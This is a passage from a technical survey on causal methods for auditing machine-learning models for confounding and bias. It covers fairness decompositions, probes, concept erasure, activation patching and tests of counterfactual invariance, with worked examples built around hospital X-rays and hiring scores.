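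On the Adult census data, where models predict income, CAFÉ was given only a rough causal ordering of the variables. It estimated that 32% of education's influence remained after retraining without education as an input. The figure for sex was 94%, because the data include a relationship column that lists people as husbands or wives. These percentages hold only if the ordering is right, and the true effects are unknown.

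Mazhar and Galhotra also tested whether a model that reads chest X-rays depends on the hospital. A simulated scanner gave each hospital's images their own style. Removing the hospital label from the inputs reduced the hospital's influence from 0.219 to 0.037. Some influence remained because the model still responded to scanner style. In a second version, where hospital and style were related only through a common cause, CAFÉ correctly estimated the hospital's influence as zero, although the hospital could still be predicted from the model's internal representation and the rate of positive predictions differed by 0.139 between hospitals.

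An effect averaged over the whole population can hide a failure. In one simulation, two paths with effects of +0.53 and −0.50 nearly cancelled. In another, the average influence was 0.076 overall but 0.39 in a group making up a tenth of the population.

CAFÉ treats every causal path from the forbidden feature as a violation. This suits a rule that a lender must not use location in any form. It would be too strict for the diagnostic tool in the hospital example, where the population affects the disease and the disease affects the lesion, so even the lesion-only model would fail a test for dependence on the population. The auditor needs a way to measure the paths separately and then decide which are acceptable.

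### Splitting an association into three parts

Fairness research has taken the distinction between direct and total effects furthest. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, split the association between a protected attribute and a decision into three parts: a direct part, which comes from the decision-maker's use of the attribute itself; an indirect part, which passes through mediators; and a spurious part, which passes through common causes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) illustrates these parts with race and a reoffending risk score, where prior record is a mediator and birthplace is a common cause.

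For an attribute A with baseline a₀ and comparison value a₁, let Y(a) be the decision if A were a, and let W(a) be the values the mediators would then take. Zhang and Bareinboim define

DE = P(Y(a₁, W(a₀)) = y | A = a) − P(Y(a₀) = y | A = a)

IE = P(Y(a₀, W(a₁)) = y | A = a) − P(Y(a₀) = y | A = a)

SE = P(Y(a₀) = y | A = a₁) − P(Y = y | A = a₀)

The direct effect (DE) is the effect of changing the attribute while keeping the mediators at their baseline values, and the indirect effect (IE) is the effect of changing the mediators while keeping the attribute at baseline. The spurious effect (SE) compares the two groups as if everyone had the baseline attribute, so any remaining difference is not caused by the attribute. The observed gap between the groups is always SE + IE − DE′, where IE is taken for the group with a₁, and DE′ is that group's direct effect for the reverse change, from a₁ to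 a₀. In a linear model, reversing the change flips the sign of the direct effect, so the gap is the sum of the three effects.

Suppose R describes the region where job applicants grew up, A their religious observance, E their education and f a hiring score:

A = 0.6R + noise

E = 0.5A + 0.3R + noise

f = 0.2A + 0.4E + 0.1R

R, A and E each have a variance of 1. The direct effect of A on f is its coefficient, 0.2. The indirect effect through education is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. For the spurious part, a difference of one unit in A goes with a difference of 0.6 in R, and each unit of R adds 0.1 directly and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 through education, which makes 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132. The slope of f on A in the data is therefore

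0.2 + 0.2 + 0.132 = 0.532

The methods discussed earlier measure different parts of this sum. If the auditor reveals only A, the conditional v(S) has a slope of 0.532. The causal v(S) and a total dependence plot, which lets education respond, both have a slope of 0.4. Partial dependence and the interventional v(S) have a slope of 0.2.

### Which parts count as bias

The simplest rule forbids any direct use of the attribute, which Zhang and Bareinboim connect with the legal idea of disparate treatment. A developer could satisfy this rule by retraining the model without A. In the example, the best linear substitute for f is then 0.5E + 0.16R. The weight on education rises from 0.4 to 0.5 because education now serves partly as a proxy for religious observance. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call such a change *induced discrimination*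 and distinguish it from direct discrimination.

Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness* in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's attribute been different, with everything the attribute affects changing accordingly. The total effect, 0.4 in the example, must therefore be zero. *Demographic parity* requires equal outcomes across groups, so the whole slope of 0.532 must be zero. The table shows how each rule changes the model.

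| Model | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Slope on A | Satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2A + 0.4E + 0.1R | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.132 | 0.532 | none of the three |
| 0.5E + 0.16R | 0 | 0.25 | 0.186 | 0.436 | no direct use |
| −0.2A + 0.4E + 0.1R | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.132 | 0.132 | counterfactual fairness |
| −0.332A + 0.4E + 0.1R | −0.332 | 0.2 | 0.132 | 0 | demographic parity |

The third model has a negative weight on religious observance, which looks like discrimination against observant applicants. The model can also be written as 0.4(E − 0.5A) + 0.1R, which subtracts from education only the part that observance produced. People who accept the same graph and numbers can still disagree about this model. A supporter of counterfactual fairness would see the subtraction as the purpose of the correction, while someone who objects to any direct use of religion would reject it.

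Researchers also disagree about the spurious part. Counterfactual fairness permits it, since changing a person's religion would not change where they grew up. Zhang and Bareinboim count it as a form of indirect discrimination and give the example of redlining, in which banks refuse services to areas whose racial make-up differs from that of other areas.

The indirect part can be acceptable too, if education matters for the job. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) objects that the indirect effect doesn't separate fair paths from unfair ones. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), Plečko and Bareinboim address this by letting the auditor exempt particular variables as business necessities. If education is exempt, the 0.2 that passes through it no longer counts against the model. However, the more finely an auditor divides the effects, the more likely it is that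 observed data alone can't determine them, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) sets a stricter standard of equal treatment. Its test trains a second model to predict people's group from the Shapley values that explain the original model's decisions about them. The original model fails if those predictions are better than chance. Even a model that used only education would fail in the example, because education is correlated with religious observance. The test can detect biases that cancel out in the final score, but it makes no exception for group differences that have legitimate reasons.

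The spurious part of this decomposition, 0.132, is an association between A and the score that would remain if the model ignored A, so reading it as the model's use of A would be a confounded explanation. Confounding in the training data can also bias the model itself, and that bias can show up as a *direct* effect. Suppose job performance depends only on education and region, as 0.4E + 0.3R, and the developer has no record of region. The best linear model is then about 0.11A + 0.51E. It gives weight to religious observance, which has no direct effect on performance, because observance carries information about the missing region.

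The size of each part also depends on whether the auditor examines the score or the final decision. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that a score can satisfy a fairness criterion even when the decision based on it does not, and separates the disparity in the score from the disparity the cut-off adds. In the hospital example, both the marker and the lesion change f, but only the marker changes the diagnosis at the hospital's cut-off of 0.5.

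## Looking for confounding inside the model's representations

The tests so far treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs, but a neural network also computes intermediate results. Each layer produces a vector of activations, which is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. The last layer usually computes the score from a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations.

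An auditor may have reason to examine this vector even when the scores seem fine. Suppose a network represents each X-ray from the hospital example by two numbers, one for the marker M and one for the lesion L, and its last layer uses only L. Erasing the marker leaves the score unchanged, and the score is independent of the marker given the diagnosis, so the model passes the tests on its outputs. But developers often keep a trained representation and fit a new last layer when they get new data. If they fit one to records from the original two hospitals, the new layer can use the marker, which predicts the disease in those records. The best new model is then f, and erasing the marker lowers its score by 0.57.

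### Information that is present and information that is used

Auditors usually examine a representation with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some variable from the activations. If a probe can predict the hospital, the representation contains information about the hospital, but that information may have a harmless source. Suppose a representation contains only the lesion. A probe that guesses population 1 whenever there is a lesion is right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, because population affects disease and disease causes lesions. Training separate probes for ill and healthy patients removes this advantage, since the lesion gives no further information about the population once the diagnosis is known.

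Information that remains within each diagnosis may still have no effect on the score. A probe would find the marker in the two-number network above, although the last layer doesn't use it. To learn whether a model uses a variable, an auditor has to change the representation and see whether the output changes.

### Comparing causal directions

In *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, Wang and Boddeti (2022) looked for causal structure in representations without changing anything. They trained a separate network for each attribute of an image, such as whether a person is smiling or has visible eyes, and used the activations just before the last layer as that attribute's representation. If smiling affects how visible the eyes are, the two representations might show the same causal direction. A mismatch could be a sign to an auditor that a network had learned something other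 than its own attribute.

Observed data don't generally reveal causal direction, so methods of this kind need an extra assumption, usually that the effect is a simpler function of the cause than the cause is of the effect. One version compares prediction errors. If a causes b, and both are on comparable scales, it expects that

mean of (b − φ(a))² ≤ mean of (a − ψ(b))²

where φ and ψ are the best predictors in each direction. Wang and Boddeti's network, NCINet, calculates both errors and combines them with other features of the data to choose between three answers: the first representation causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other.

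There is no large collection of real representations whose causal relations are known, so NCINet was trained on artificial pairs from five families of functions. Training also penalised features that reveal which family produced a pair, to stop NCINet from relying on patterns specific to one family. On pairs from a family left out of training, NCINet was right 75% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method and 33% for guessing. All five methods compared did worst on linear functions. This makes sense because if a straight line relates two standardised variables with correlation ρ, the prediction error is 1 − ρ² in both directions.

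Wang and Boddeti then selected real images so that the labels had a particular relation, for example between a visible forehead and an open mouth. In most cases, NCINet found the same relation between the representations as between the labels. The agreement improved as the networks trained and fell when they overfitted. In an unselected collection of faces, smiling appeared from the labels to have a very weak effect on the visibility of the eyes. Only about 20% of the subsets of representations showed the same effect, and the rest showed no causal relation.

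That last result is hard to interpret because, as Wang and Boddeti acknowledge, NCINet performs poorly on weak relations. A more basic problem is that both networks compute their representations from the same image, so overwriting one representation would not affect the other. NCINet therefore detects a statistical trace of how the attributes were related in the data.

A match between representations and labels is therefore not evidence against bias. The representations reproduced the relation between foreheads and mouths even though it was artificial. Wang and Boddeti also note that telling a direct causal relation from one produced by a hidden common cause requires strong assumptions, and this is the distinction an auditor of confounding most needs to make.

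### Setting one attribute from outside

Data from interventions allow a firmer test. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) describes an X-ray system with one representation for the lung inflammation of pneumonia (A) and another for fluid around the lungs (B). Pneumonia can cause fluid, so A → B. The two often occur together in ordinary records, so the pneumonia representation may also include information about fluid. If an intervention sets B, the arrow from A to B disappears and the two attributes become independent. Their representations should then become independent too. If they don't, at least one of them contains information about the other's attribute.

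A linear example shows why ordinary training causes this. Suppose a model predicts A from separate noisy readings of A and B, and B equals A in ordinary data. The reading of B is then effectively a second measurement of A. If A, B and both noise terms have a variance of 1, the best predictor gives each reading a weight of 0.33. If half the training data come from interventions that set B independently of A, the weights become 0.47 for A's reading and 0.13 for B's. B's weight reaches zero only when all the data come from interventions. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove this more generally for linear models, so adding interventional data to ordinary training reduces the dependence without removing it.

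A normalised form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (NHSIC) measures the dependence between the two representations, based on whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. It is 0 for independent representations and 1 for identical ones.

The first experiment used artificial data in which each point lies on the blade of a windmill. A determines the blade, and B determines the distance from the centre. A and B are always equal in ordinary data, and B is easier to read. Only 400 of the 40,000 training points came from interventions on B. The trained network predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data but only 59% on interventional data, where the dependence between the representations was 0.79. Giving the two kinds of data equal weight in training raised accuracy on interventional data to 69% and lowered the dependence to 0.54.

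In a larger set of networks, the dependence and the relative loss of accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81. Every network that lost a lot of accuracy had strongly dependent representations, but so did some that lost little. Accuracy alone, even on interventional data, would not have revealed the dependence in those networks.

Sreekumar and Boddeti also penalise the dependence during training. Their method, RepLIn, minimises

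prediction error + λ₁ × NHSIC(F_A, F_B) + λ₂ × (a penalty for weak dependence of each representation on its own label)

where F_A and F_B are the two representations and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The second term applies only to interventional data, because A and B really are related in the rest. The third is necessary because a representation that contains nothing is independent of everything. The table gives the accuracy of predicting A on interventional windmill data.

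| Training data from interventions | Ordinary training | Equal weighting | Best other method | RepLIn | RepLIn, equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 74% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| 10% | 63% | 74% | 80% | 83% | 88% |
| 1% | 60% | 70% | 74% | 68% | 78% |

When only 1% of the data were interventional, the penalty alone did better than ordinary training but slightly worse than equal weighting alone, and the two together did best. RepLIn also reduced the loss of accuracy on face photographs and online comments. To detect smiles, the ordinary network sometimes relied on hair and hats, while RepLIn relied mainly on the lips. In a five-variable graph, RepLIn raised the accuracy of predicting one of the variables from 80% to 95% when half the data were interventional, but gave no clear benefit when the share was 10% or less.

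The "interventions" in the face and comment experiments consisted of selecting existing examples. Choosing photographs so that smiling is unrelated to gender may leave other associations in place. A real intervention on an attribute would break every link between it and its causes.

Whether a remaining dependence is a bias again depends on the task. Fluid is real evidence of pneumonia, so the dependence is a defect only if the score is meant to measure inflammation alone, for example because heart failure could also have caused the fluid.

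### Removing a concept from the representation

Without interventional data, an auditor can try to remove a concept from the representation and treat the resulting change in the output as the concept's effect. The simplest approach is linear erasure. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the smallest change to the representation after which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. To do this, it removes all covariance between the representation and the concept.

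Linear erasure can remove too much. In the hospital representation (M, L), LEACE removes the marker's number, but it also changes the lesion's number to L − 0.43(M − 0.5), because marked images show lesions more often. The lesion-only model's average score then falls by 0.13 on marked images and rises by 0.13 on unmarked ones. An auditor would conclude that the marker changes the score by 0.26, when its true effect is zero. That 0.26 is the gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked images, so erasure reproduces the confounded estimate it was meant to avoid. This may help explain erasure's poor score in the LIBERTy benchmark.

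*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar criticism of an earlier method, which repeatedly trains linear classifiers to find a concept and removes the directions they use. That method tends to overestimate a concept's effect because it doesn't preserve other concepts correlated with it. *CausaLM* instead starts from a causal graph of the concepts behind a text. In the paper's example, a classifier judges the sentiment of political news, and an auditor wants to know whether it responds to the adjectives or to the politician under discussion. The choice of politician may affect the choice of adjectives, or the two may have a common cause.

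The method further trains a copy of BERT, the language model that supplies the classifier's representations, on two tasks. An adversarial task removes information about the adjectives, while a control task preserves information about the politician. The resulting *counterfactual representation* should be the same for two texts that differ only in their adjectives. Without the control task, a representation that had lost all information about the text would also meet this condition. The estimated effect, called TReATE, is the absolute difference between the classifier's average outputs with the ordinary and counterfactual representations, summed over the classes.

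Because this definition compares averages, changes in opposite directions can cancel. In the hospital example, a classifier trained on a representation without the marker would be the lesion-only model. Its scores differ from those of f by 0.16 to 0.41 on individual images, but both models have an average score of 0.5, so TReATE would be zero. An auditor should therefore also compare the outputs case by case. Even then, the result differs from the effect of erasing the marker from an image, because Feder and colleagues remove the concept before the classifier learns its task, so the classifier can adapt to its absence. For an image with a marker but no lesion, the score falls from 0.61 under f to 0.20 under the lesion-only model, whereas erasing the marker from the image lowers the score under f to 0.04.

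Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, uses removal to correct a model. His method needs a record of the unwanted variable C for every image, including those in the test set, and works on the features just before the last layer:

1. Using the training data, fit each feature X to the label and the unwanted variable: X = μ + β_Y Y + β_C C + residual.
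2. Subtract only the unwanted variable's part, which gives X\* = X − β_C C.
3. Train a new logistic regression on the adjusted features.

Including the label in the first step avoids the problem with LEACE. In the hospital representation, the lesion doesn't depend on the marker once the diagnosis is known, so β_C is zero for the lesion and the method doesn't change it. For the marker's number, β_C is 1, so the subtraction removes it completely.

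Chaibub Neto tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In the training data, 98% of the first group were green and 98% of the second were red. Without adjustment, accuracy fell steeply as the link between colour and group weakened or reversed in the test data. With adjustment, accuracy stayed high throughout, though it was lower than the unadjusted accuracy when the link was unchanged, because colour was still useful in that case. Among digits with the same label, the adjusted scores were also nearly uncorrelated with colour.

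These results depend on the new classifier being linear. Random forests trained on the adjusted features could still use colour, much as they recovered age in the mPower data. The hospital example shows how this can happen if C is the hospital instead of the marker. The marker's number becomes M − 0.9H, which is uncorrelated with the disease. But it equals 0.1 or −0.9 for patients from population 1 and 0 or 1 for patients from population 0, so a decision tree can recover the hospital perfectly.

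Confounding can also enter through the concept labels. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) considers models that first predict concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use these to predict the class. In its causal graph, a hidden variable affects both the image and the concept labels. For example, poor lighting may darken a photograph and also mislead the people who label the wing. A network trained on these labels learns to respond to the lighting, but the explanation attributes its prediction to the wing's colour.

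The correction uses a two-stage regression from research on instrumental variables. It replaces each concept label with the average for the image's class, then trains the network to predict these averages. If lighting is unrelated to species, its influence on the labels averages out. But the correction would not work in the hospital example if radiologists were more likely to report a lesion when they saw a marker. Because 86% of ill patients' images have markers, the average lesion label for ill patients would still be too high.

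### Patching activations

An auditor can also intervene on the model's computation while it runs. In *activation patching*, the auditor runs the model on one input and saves a component's activation, then runs the model on a second input with the saved value replacing that component's activation. The later layers compute as usual. This is a do-operation in which the variables are the network's components, and the auditor knows all the mechanisms because they are the network's code and weights.

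In the two-number network for f, an auditor could run an image with a marker and a lesion and replace the marker's number with its value from an unmarked copy of the image. The score would fall from 0.96 to 0.39. In the network whose last layer ignores the marker, the same replacement would not change the score, although a probe would detect the marker in both networks.

*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied patching to medical models that answer questions about images. These models may follow a misleading sentence even when the image contradicts it, which Zhu and colleagues call arbitration failure. They may also give a definite answer when the relevant part of the image is hidden, which they call brake failure. The aim was to find the attention heads responsible, which are small components that move information between positions in the input. The smaller models in the study have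 more than a thousand heads.

Zhu and colleagues argue that ranking heads by how active they are when a model fails is a confounded way to find the heads that cause the failures. For example, an ambiguous image may make a head more active and separately make a wrong answer more likely, so the head would rank highly even if it had no effect on the answer. In their graph, a hidden variable U affects both the head and the output, which opens the back-door path head ← U → output. Patching or switching off the head removes the arrow from U to the head. They base this argument on the graph. Their main experiments compare the chosen heads with random ones, so the results don't show how badly a ranking by activity would do in practice.

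Their search for the heads behind arbitration failure starts with whole layers. They measure the model's preference for the wrong answer as

δ = log p(wrong answer) − log p(right answer)

and compute it with and without the misleading sentence. They then patch one layer at a time, using activations from the run without the sentence, and see how far δ returns to its original value. Within the layers that matter most, they switch off single heads by scaling their output almost to zero. They keep the heads whose removal reduces δ substantially without much effect on ordinary questions. The table shows how often two models followed the misleading text on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images.

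| Model and position of the misleading text | All heads on | Random heads off | Selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B, before the question | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Hulu-Med 4B, before the answer | 98% | 99% | 70% |
| InternVL3.5 4B, before the question | 22% | 24% | 7% |
| InternVL3.5 4B, before the answer | 61% | 78% | 19% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, but the 70% in the second row means that other parts of Hulu-Med also cause the text to override the image. For brake failure, switching off six other heads in Hulu-Med raised the share of "unknown" answers to masked images from 38% to 65%, compared with 45% for random heads. The heads behind this failure were in later layers than those behind arbitration failure.

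Zhu and colleagues seem too generous in describing the side effects as minimal. On ordinary questions that Hulu-Med had answered correctly before, accuracy fell to 96% without the arbitration heads and to 91% without the brake heads. Switching off a head also removes its other functions, and it sets the head's output near zero, which may rarely happen in normal use.

Zhu and colleagues' probes illustrate the difference between information that is present in a model and information the model uses. One probe predicted whether the input contained conflicting text, and another predicted whether the model would follow it. The first became accurate three to five layers before the second reached its peak accuracy. After the researchers switched off the arbitration heads, the first probe was as accurate as before, but the second was much less accurate. The model also followed the conflicting text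 less often, although it still encoded the conflict.

### Representations that lose a confounder

A representation can also contain too little information. Investigators increasingly compress patients' records into a few numbers and use these to adjust for confounding. In the hospital example, estimating the marker's effect on the disease requires holding the hospital fixed. If the compressed records no longer identify the hospital, the estimate could be as high as 0.72, although the true effect is zero. A developer who removed information about the hospital to prevent a shortcut would make the representation useless for this adjustment.

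Cao (2026), in *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough*, studies representations from autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress a record and then rebuild it. A rare diagnosis contributes little to the rebuilding error, so an autoencoder may drop it, even if it strongly affects both treatment and outcome. Cao proves that no training objective computed from the patients' records alone can rule this out. For example, two populations could have identical records but differ in how patients come to be treated. In the first, a coin toss decides who is treated and the lost diagnosis affects nothing. In the second, the diagnosis affects both treatment and outcome. The representation is adequate only in the first population, but any such objective gives it the same score in both.

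Cao's simulations estimated how much of a treatment's effect passed through a mediator, using a representation that had lost a code that 10% of patients had. With 1,000 patients, only 38% of the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. With 3,000 patients, only 1.5% did, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value. When the autoencoder used four numbers for each type of data instead of one, the reconstruction error fell from 31.0 to 18.6, but the bias rose from 0.08 to 0.19.

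The estimate of the treatment's overall effect was almost unbiased. Cao takes this as a sign that mediation analysis requires more from a representation than estimating the overall effect does, but the simulation's design may have contributed to the small bias. In Cao's formula for linear models, the overall bias depends on the sum of the lost variable's direct effect on the outcome and its effect through the mediator. These two effects probably had opposite signs in the simulation and nearly cancelled.

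Cao proposes four diagnostics:

- **Missing information.** Predict the treatment, mediator and outcome from the representation, then again with the original record added. If the predictions improve on held-out data, the representation has lost something relevant. With 3,000 patients, this test flagged the faulty representation every time and never flagged an adequate one. When the lost code was a weaker confounder, it detected the problem in 28% of runs with 1,000 patients and 99% with 3,000.
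- **Leakage of the treatment.** Check how well the representation predicts who was treated. If it does so almost perfectly, it may contain the treatment itself, and there are no comparable untreated patients.
- **Sensitivity.** Repeat the analysis with representations of different sizes and kinds, and report the range of estimates. In the simulations, the range was about 0.11 whether or not the lost code was a confounder, so it gave no warning.
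- **Choice of representation.** Choose the representation that best predicts the treatment, mediator and outcome instead of the one that best rebuilds the record. With 3,000 patients this choice actually gave a larger bias (0.16) than choosing by reconstruction (0.13), because every candidate had lost information about the code.

Only the missing-information test detected the problem, and passing it doesn't prove that a representation is adequate. The test also can't detect a confounder that was never in the records. The remedy that worked was to add the lost code back unchanged, along with two laboratory values. This raised the share of intervals containing the true value to 96.5%, but the remedy requires investigators to know in advance which variables are important confounders.

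## Can observed data show that a model ignores a confounder?

Many auditors have only a model's scores, the true labels and a record of the suspected confounder or shortcut. In the hospital example, such records were enough to find the marker's effect on the score. People who rely on independence tests hope that this holds more widely, but people who rely on interventions doubt it, because a model may pass a test while still responding to the variable, or fail one without responding to it.

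### Counterfactual invariance

Engineers often check a text classifier by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and looking at whether the output changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this kind of stress test into a definition. Let Z be the variable that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

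f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from cases with a total probability of zero. In the hospital example, the lesion-only model is counterfactually invariant to the marker, and the model that reads both marker and lesion is not. When Z is a protected attribute, the definition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

Nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′) for the same case, so we can't confirm invariance directly from records. Veitch and colleagues instead derive the patterns that an invariant model's scores must show in observed data. An invariant model can use only the part of the input that Z does not affect, written X⊥. How X⊥ relates to Z in the data depends on the causal graph, and we can work it out using d-separation.

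In an anticausal task, the label causes X⊥. For example, a model might predict a film's star rating (Y) from the text of a review, where Z is the film's genre. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, and fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more generously than horror fans do. Every path from genre to X⊥ goes through the rating and then follows the arrow Y → X⊥, so holding the rating fixed blocks them all.

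In a causal task, X⊥ affects the label Y. Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also vote reviews helpful more often, which would make product type a common cause of Z and Y. Every path from Z to X⊥ then passes through Y, with arrows pointing into Y from both sides (→ Y ←). Y is therefore a collider and blocks these paths unless we condition on it.

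These arguments prove most of the theorem on what Veitch and colleagues call the observable signatures of invariance:

| Causal structure | Signature of an invariant model |
|---|---|
| Anticausal | f is independent of Z given Y |
| Causal, with confounding but no selection | f is independent of Z |
| Causal, with selection but no confounding, purely spurious association | f is independent of Z given Y |

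Selection here means that a case's chance of entering the data depends on Y and Z. An association is *purely spurious* if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once X⊥ and Z are known.

### Testing for the wrong signature

The two signatures are generally incompatible, so an auditor who gets the causal direction wrong will object to good models. The lesion-only model fails a test of plain independence because its average score is 0.26 higher on marked images. A developer could equalise the averages by subtracting 0.26 from the score of every marked image. But this would introduce the dependence it was meant to remove, because erasing a marker would then raise the score by 0.26, whereas before it had no effect.

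An auditor can just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model depends on sentiment when it doesn't. Suppose readers find a review helpful if it has useful content or is about a book. Half of all reviews have useful content and half are about books, independently of each other. Book reviews are always positive, and all other reviews are negative. A model that uses only the content is invariant to sentiment. But among the helpful reviews, every negative one has useful content and only half of the positive ones do. An auditor who held helpfulness fixed would therefore conclude that the model penalises positive sentiment.

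Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the language model BERT on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating one signature or the other. The penalty used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. In one experiment, they added one meaningless suffix to "the" and "and" when Z was 1, turning "the" into "thexxxxx", and a different suffix when Z was 0. The label was whether the reviewer had given a high rating, and Z agreed with it in 30% of the training reviews. Swapping the suffixes produces an exact counterfactual. With the conditional penalty, which matches this anticausal task, swapping changed 1.4% of the predicted labels. The best result with the plain penalty was 2.8%, and a plain penalty strong enough to make the model largely invariant also made it much less accurate.

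A second experiment used the reviews' real sentiment as Z and swapped positive adjectives with negative ones. The anticausal task was to predict from the text whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. Here the plain penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was without a penalty.

### What invariance does for accuracy

Developers care about invariance mostly because they expect it to help on new data. Veitch and colleagues consider new populations that share the training data's causal graph and label frequency but differ in the confounder's distribution or the selection rule. They prove that, for squared error or cross-entropy, the invariant model with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error of all invariant models in the new population. This result needs no further conditions in an anticausal task. In a causal task, the association must be purely spurious,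 and there must be either confounding or selection, but not both. If there is confounding, X⊥ and the confounder must also contribute to the label additively.

In the anticausal case, the mechanism P(X⊥ | Y) and the label frequency P(Y) both stay the same, so by Bayes' rule P(Y | X⊥) does too. This is why the lesion-only model's accuracy stayed at 0.80 when the two hospital populations swapped disease rates. When the disease instead became rare in both populations, P(Y) changed and the same model overstated the risk.

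The theorem ranks invariant models only against each other, and a model that is not invariant may perform better in every population. Suppose pneumonia leaves a certain sign on X-rays only in older patients. The sign proves the diagnosis in any population, but a model that is invariant to age has to ignore it, because the sign would be absent if the patient were younger. Veitch and colleagues show that this can't happen when the association is purely spurious. If the association is purely spurious and each value of Z occurs with more than one label, the best invariant model has the best worst-case performance of any model.

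The experiments support this. In the helpfulness task, sentiment and label agreed in 30% of the training reviews, and an ordinary model did worse than chance on test data in which they agreed in 80%. Models with the matching penalty did better on such shifted data and somewhat worse on data that resembled the training set. Another test used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words like "not" often indicate that the second sentence contradicts the first. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the group of pairs with the lowest accuracy, while the plain penalty didn't help. Too strong a penalty made the model give the same answer to every pair, which satisfies any independence test.

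### A model that passes and still responds

Suppose a technician places a marker on a random side of each X-ray, with Z = 1 for right and Z = 0 for left. The archive's software then mirrors a random half of the images, and a hidden variable U is 1 for mirrored images and 0 for the rest. Z and U both act like fair coins. The marker appears on the right of the stored image exactly when Z and U differ. Let X = 1 in that case and X = 0 otherwise, and let the model's output be f = X.

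The output is 1 for half of the images with Z = 1 and for half of those with Z = 0, so f is independent of Z. Holding the diagnosis fixed doesn't change this, because neither coin is related to the disease. Yet if the technician had put the marker on the other side and the software had treated the image in the same way, the prediction would have changed for every patient. Even a randomised experiment on Z would not reveal this effect, since the average output would be 0.5 in both arms.

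In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) use the same construction to distinguish distributional invariance from counterfactual invariance. Distributional invariance means that changing Z leaves the distribution of outputs the same, while counterfactual invariance means that it leaves each individual output the same. They prove that independence between the output and Z given a set of variables is equivalent to distributional invariance given that set, provided that adjusting for the set gives the correct effect of Z on the output. An independence test can therefore support a claim of distributional invariance if the graph is right, but counterfactual invariance is a stronger claim.

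An example with a yes-or-no output and a yes-or-no Z shows how much stronger counterfactual invariance is than independence. Each case can behave in one of four ways: its output is always 0, always 1, the same as Z, or the opposite of Z. Suppose Z is random and half of the outputs are 1 in each group. These records would fit a population in which no case responds to Z, but they would fit equally well if half the cases followed Z and half opposed it. The share of predictions that flipping Z would change could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no set of independences bounds the degree of counterfactual invariance.

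The output rates can still limit how many predictions depend on Z. If a model flags 10% of cases in each group, predictions that follow Z and predictions that oppose it must be equally common, and neither can exceed 10% of the total, so flipping Z can change at most 20% of predictions. A pass is therefore more informative for a model that flags few cases than for one that flags half of them.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete causal models with the required independences, the exactly invariant ones have measure zero. Roughly, this means that a model picked at random from this group would almost never be invariant. This weakens the tests less than it seems to, because an auditor who assumes faithfulness has already ruled out exact cancellations like the one between the two responses in the coin example. If it was already plausible that the model ignores Z, a pass makes this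 more plausible, because the alternative requires such a cancellation.

If the developer trained the model to pass the test, cancellation is no longer a coincidence. A model can satisfy a penalty on dependence equally well by ignoring Z or by responding to Z in ways that offset something else. The model that subtracted 0.26 from marked images passed a comparison of averages in the second way. The low 1.4% rate in the suffix experiment is encouraging, but the suffix depended only on Z, so the model had no second random variable to combine it with.

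Exact invariance may also be too strict a requirement. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost all discrete causal models, a learned model's output is invariant to Z only if the learned model uses nothing that Z affects. If a patient's sex affects everything in an X-ray, the only invariant model gives every patient the same score.

### A model that fails without using the confounder

A test that holds the diagnosis fixed treats all ill patients as alike. Suppose that among the ill, 80% of old patients but only 40% of young ones are severely ill. A model reads nothing but severity, and gives severe cases 0.9 and mild cases 0.6. Its average scores among ill patients are

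old: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

young: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72

The gap of 0.12 makes the model look biased by age. Among patients with the same severity there is no gap at all.

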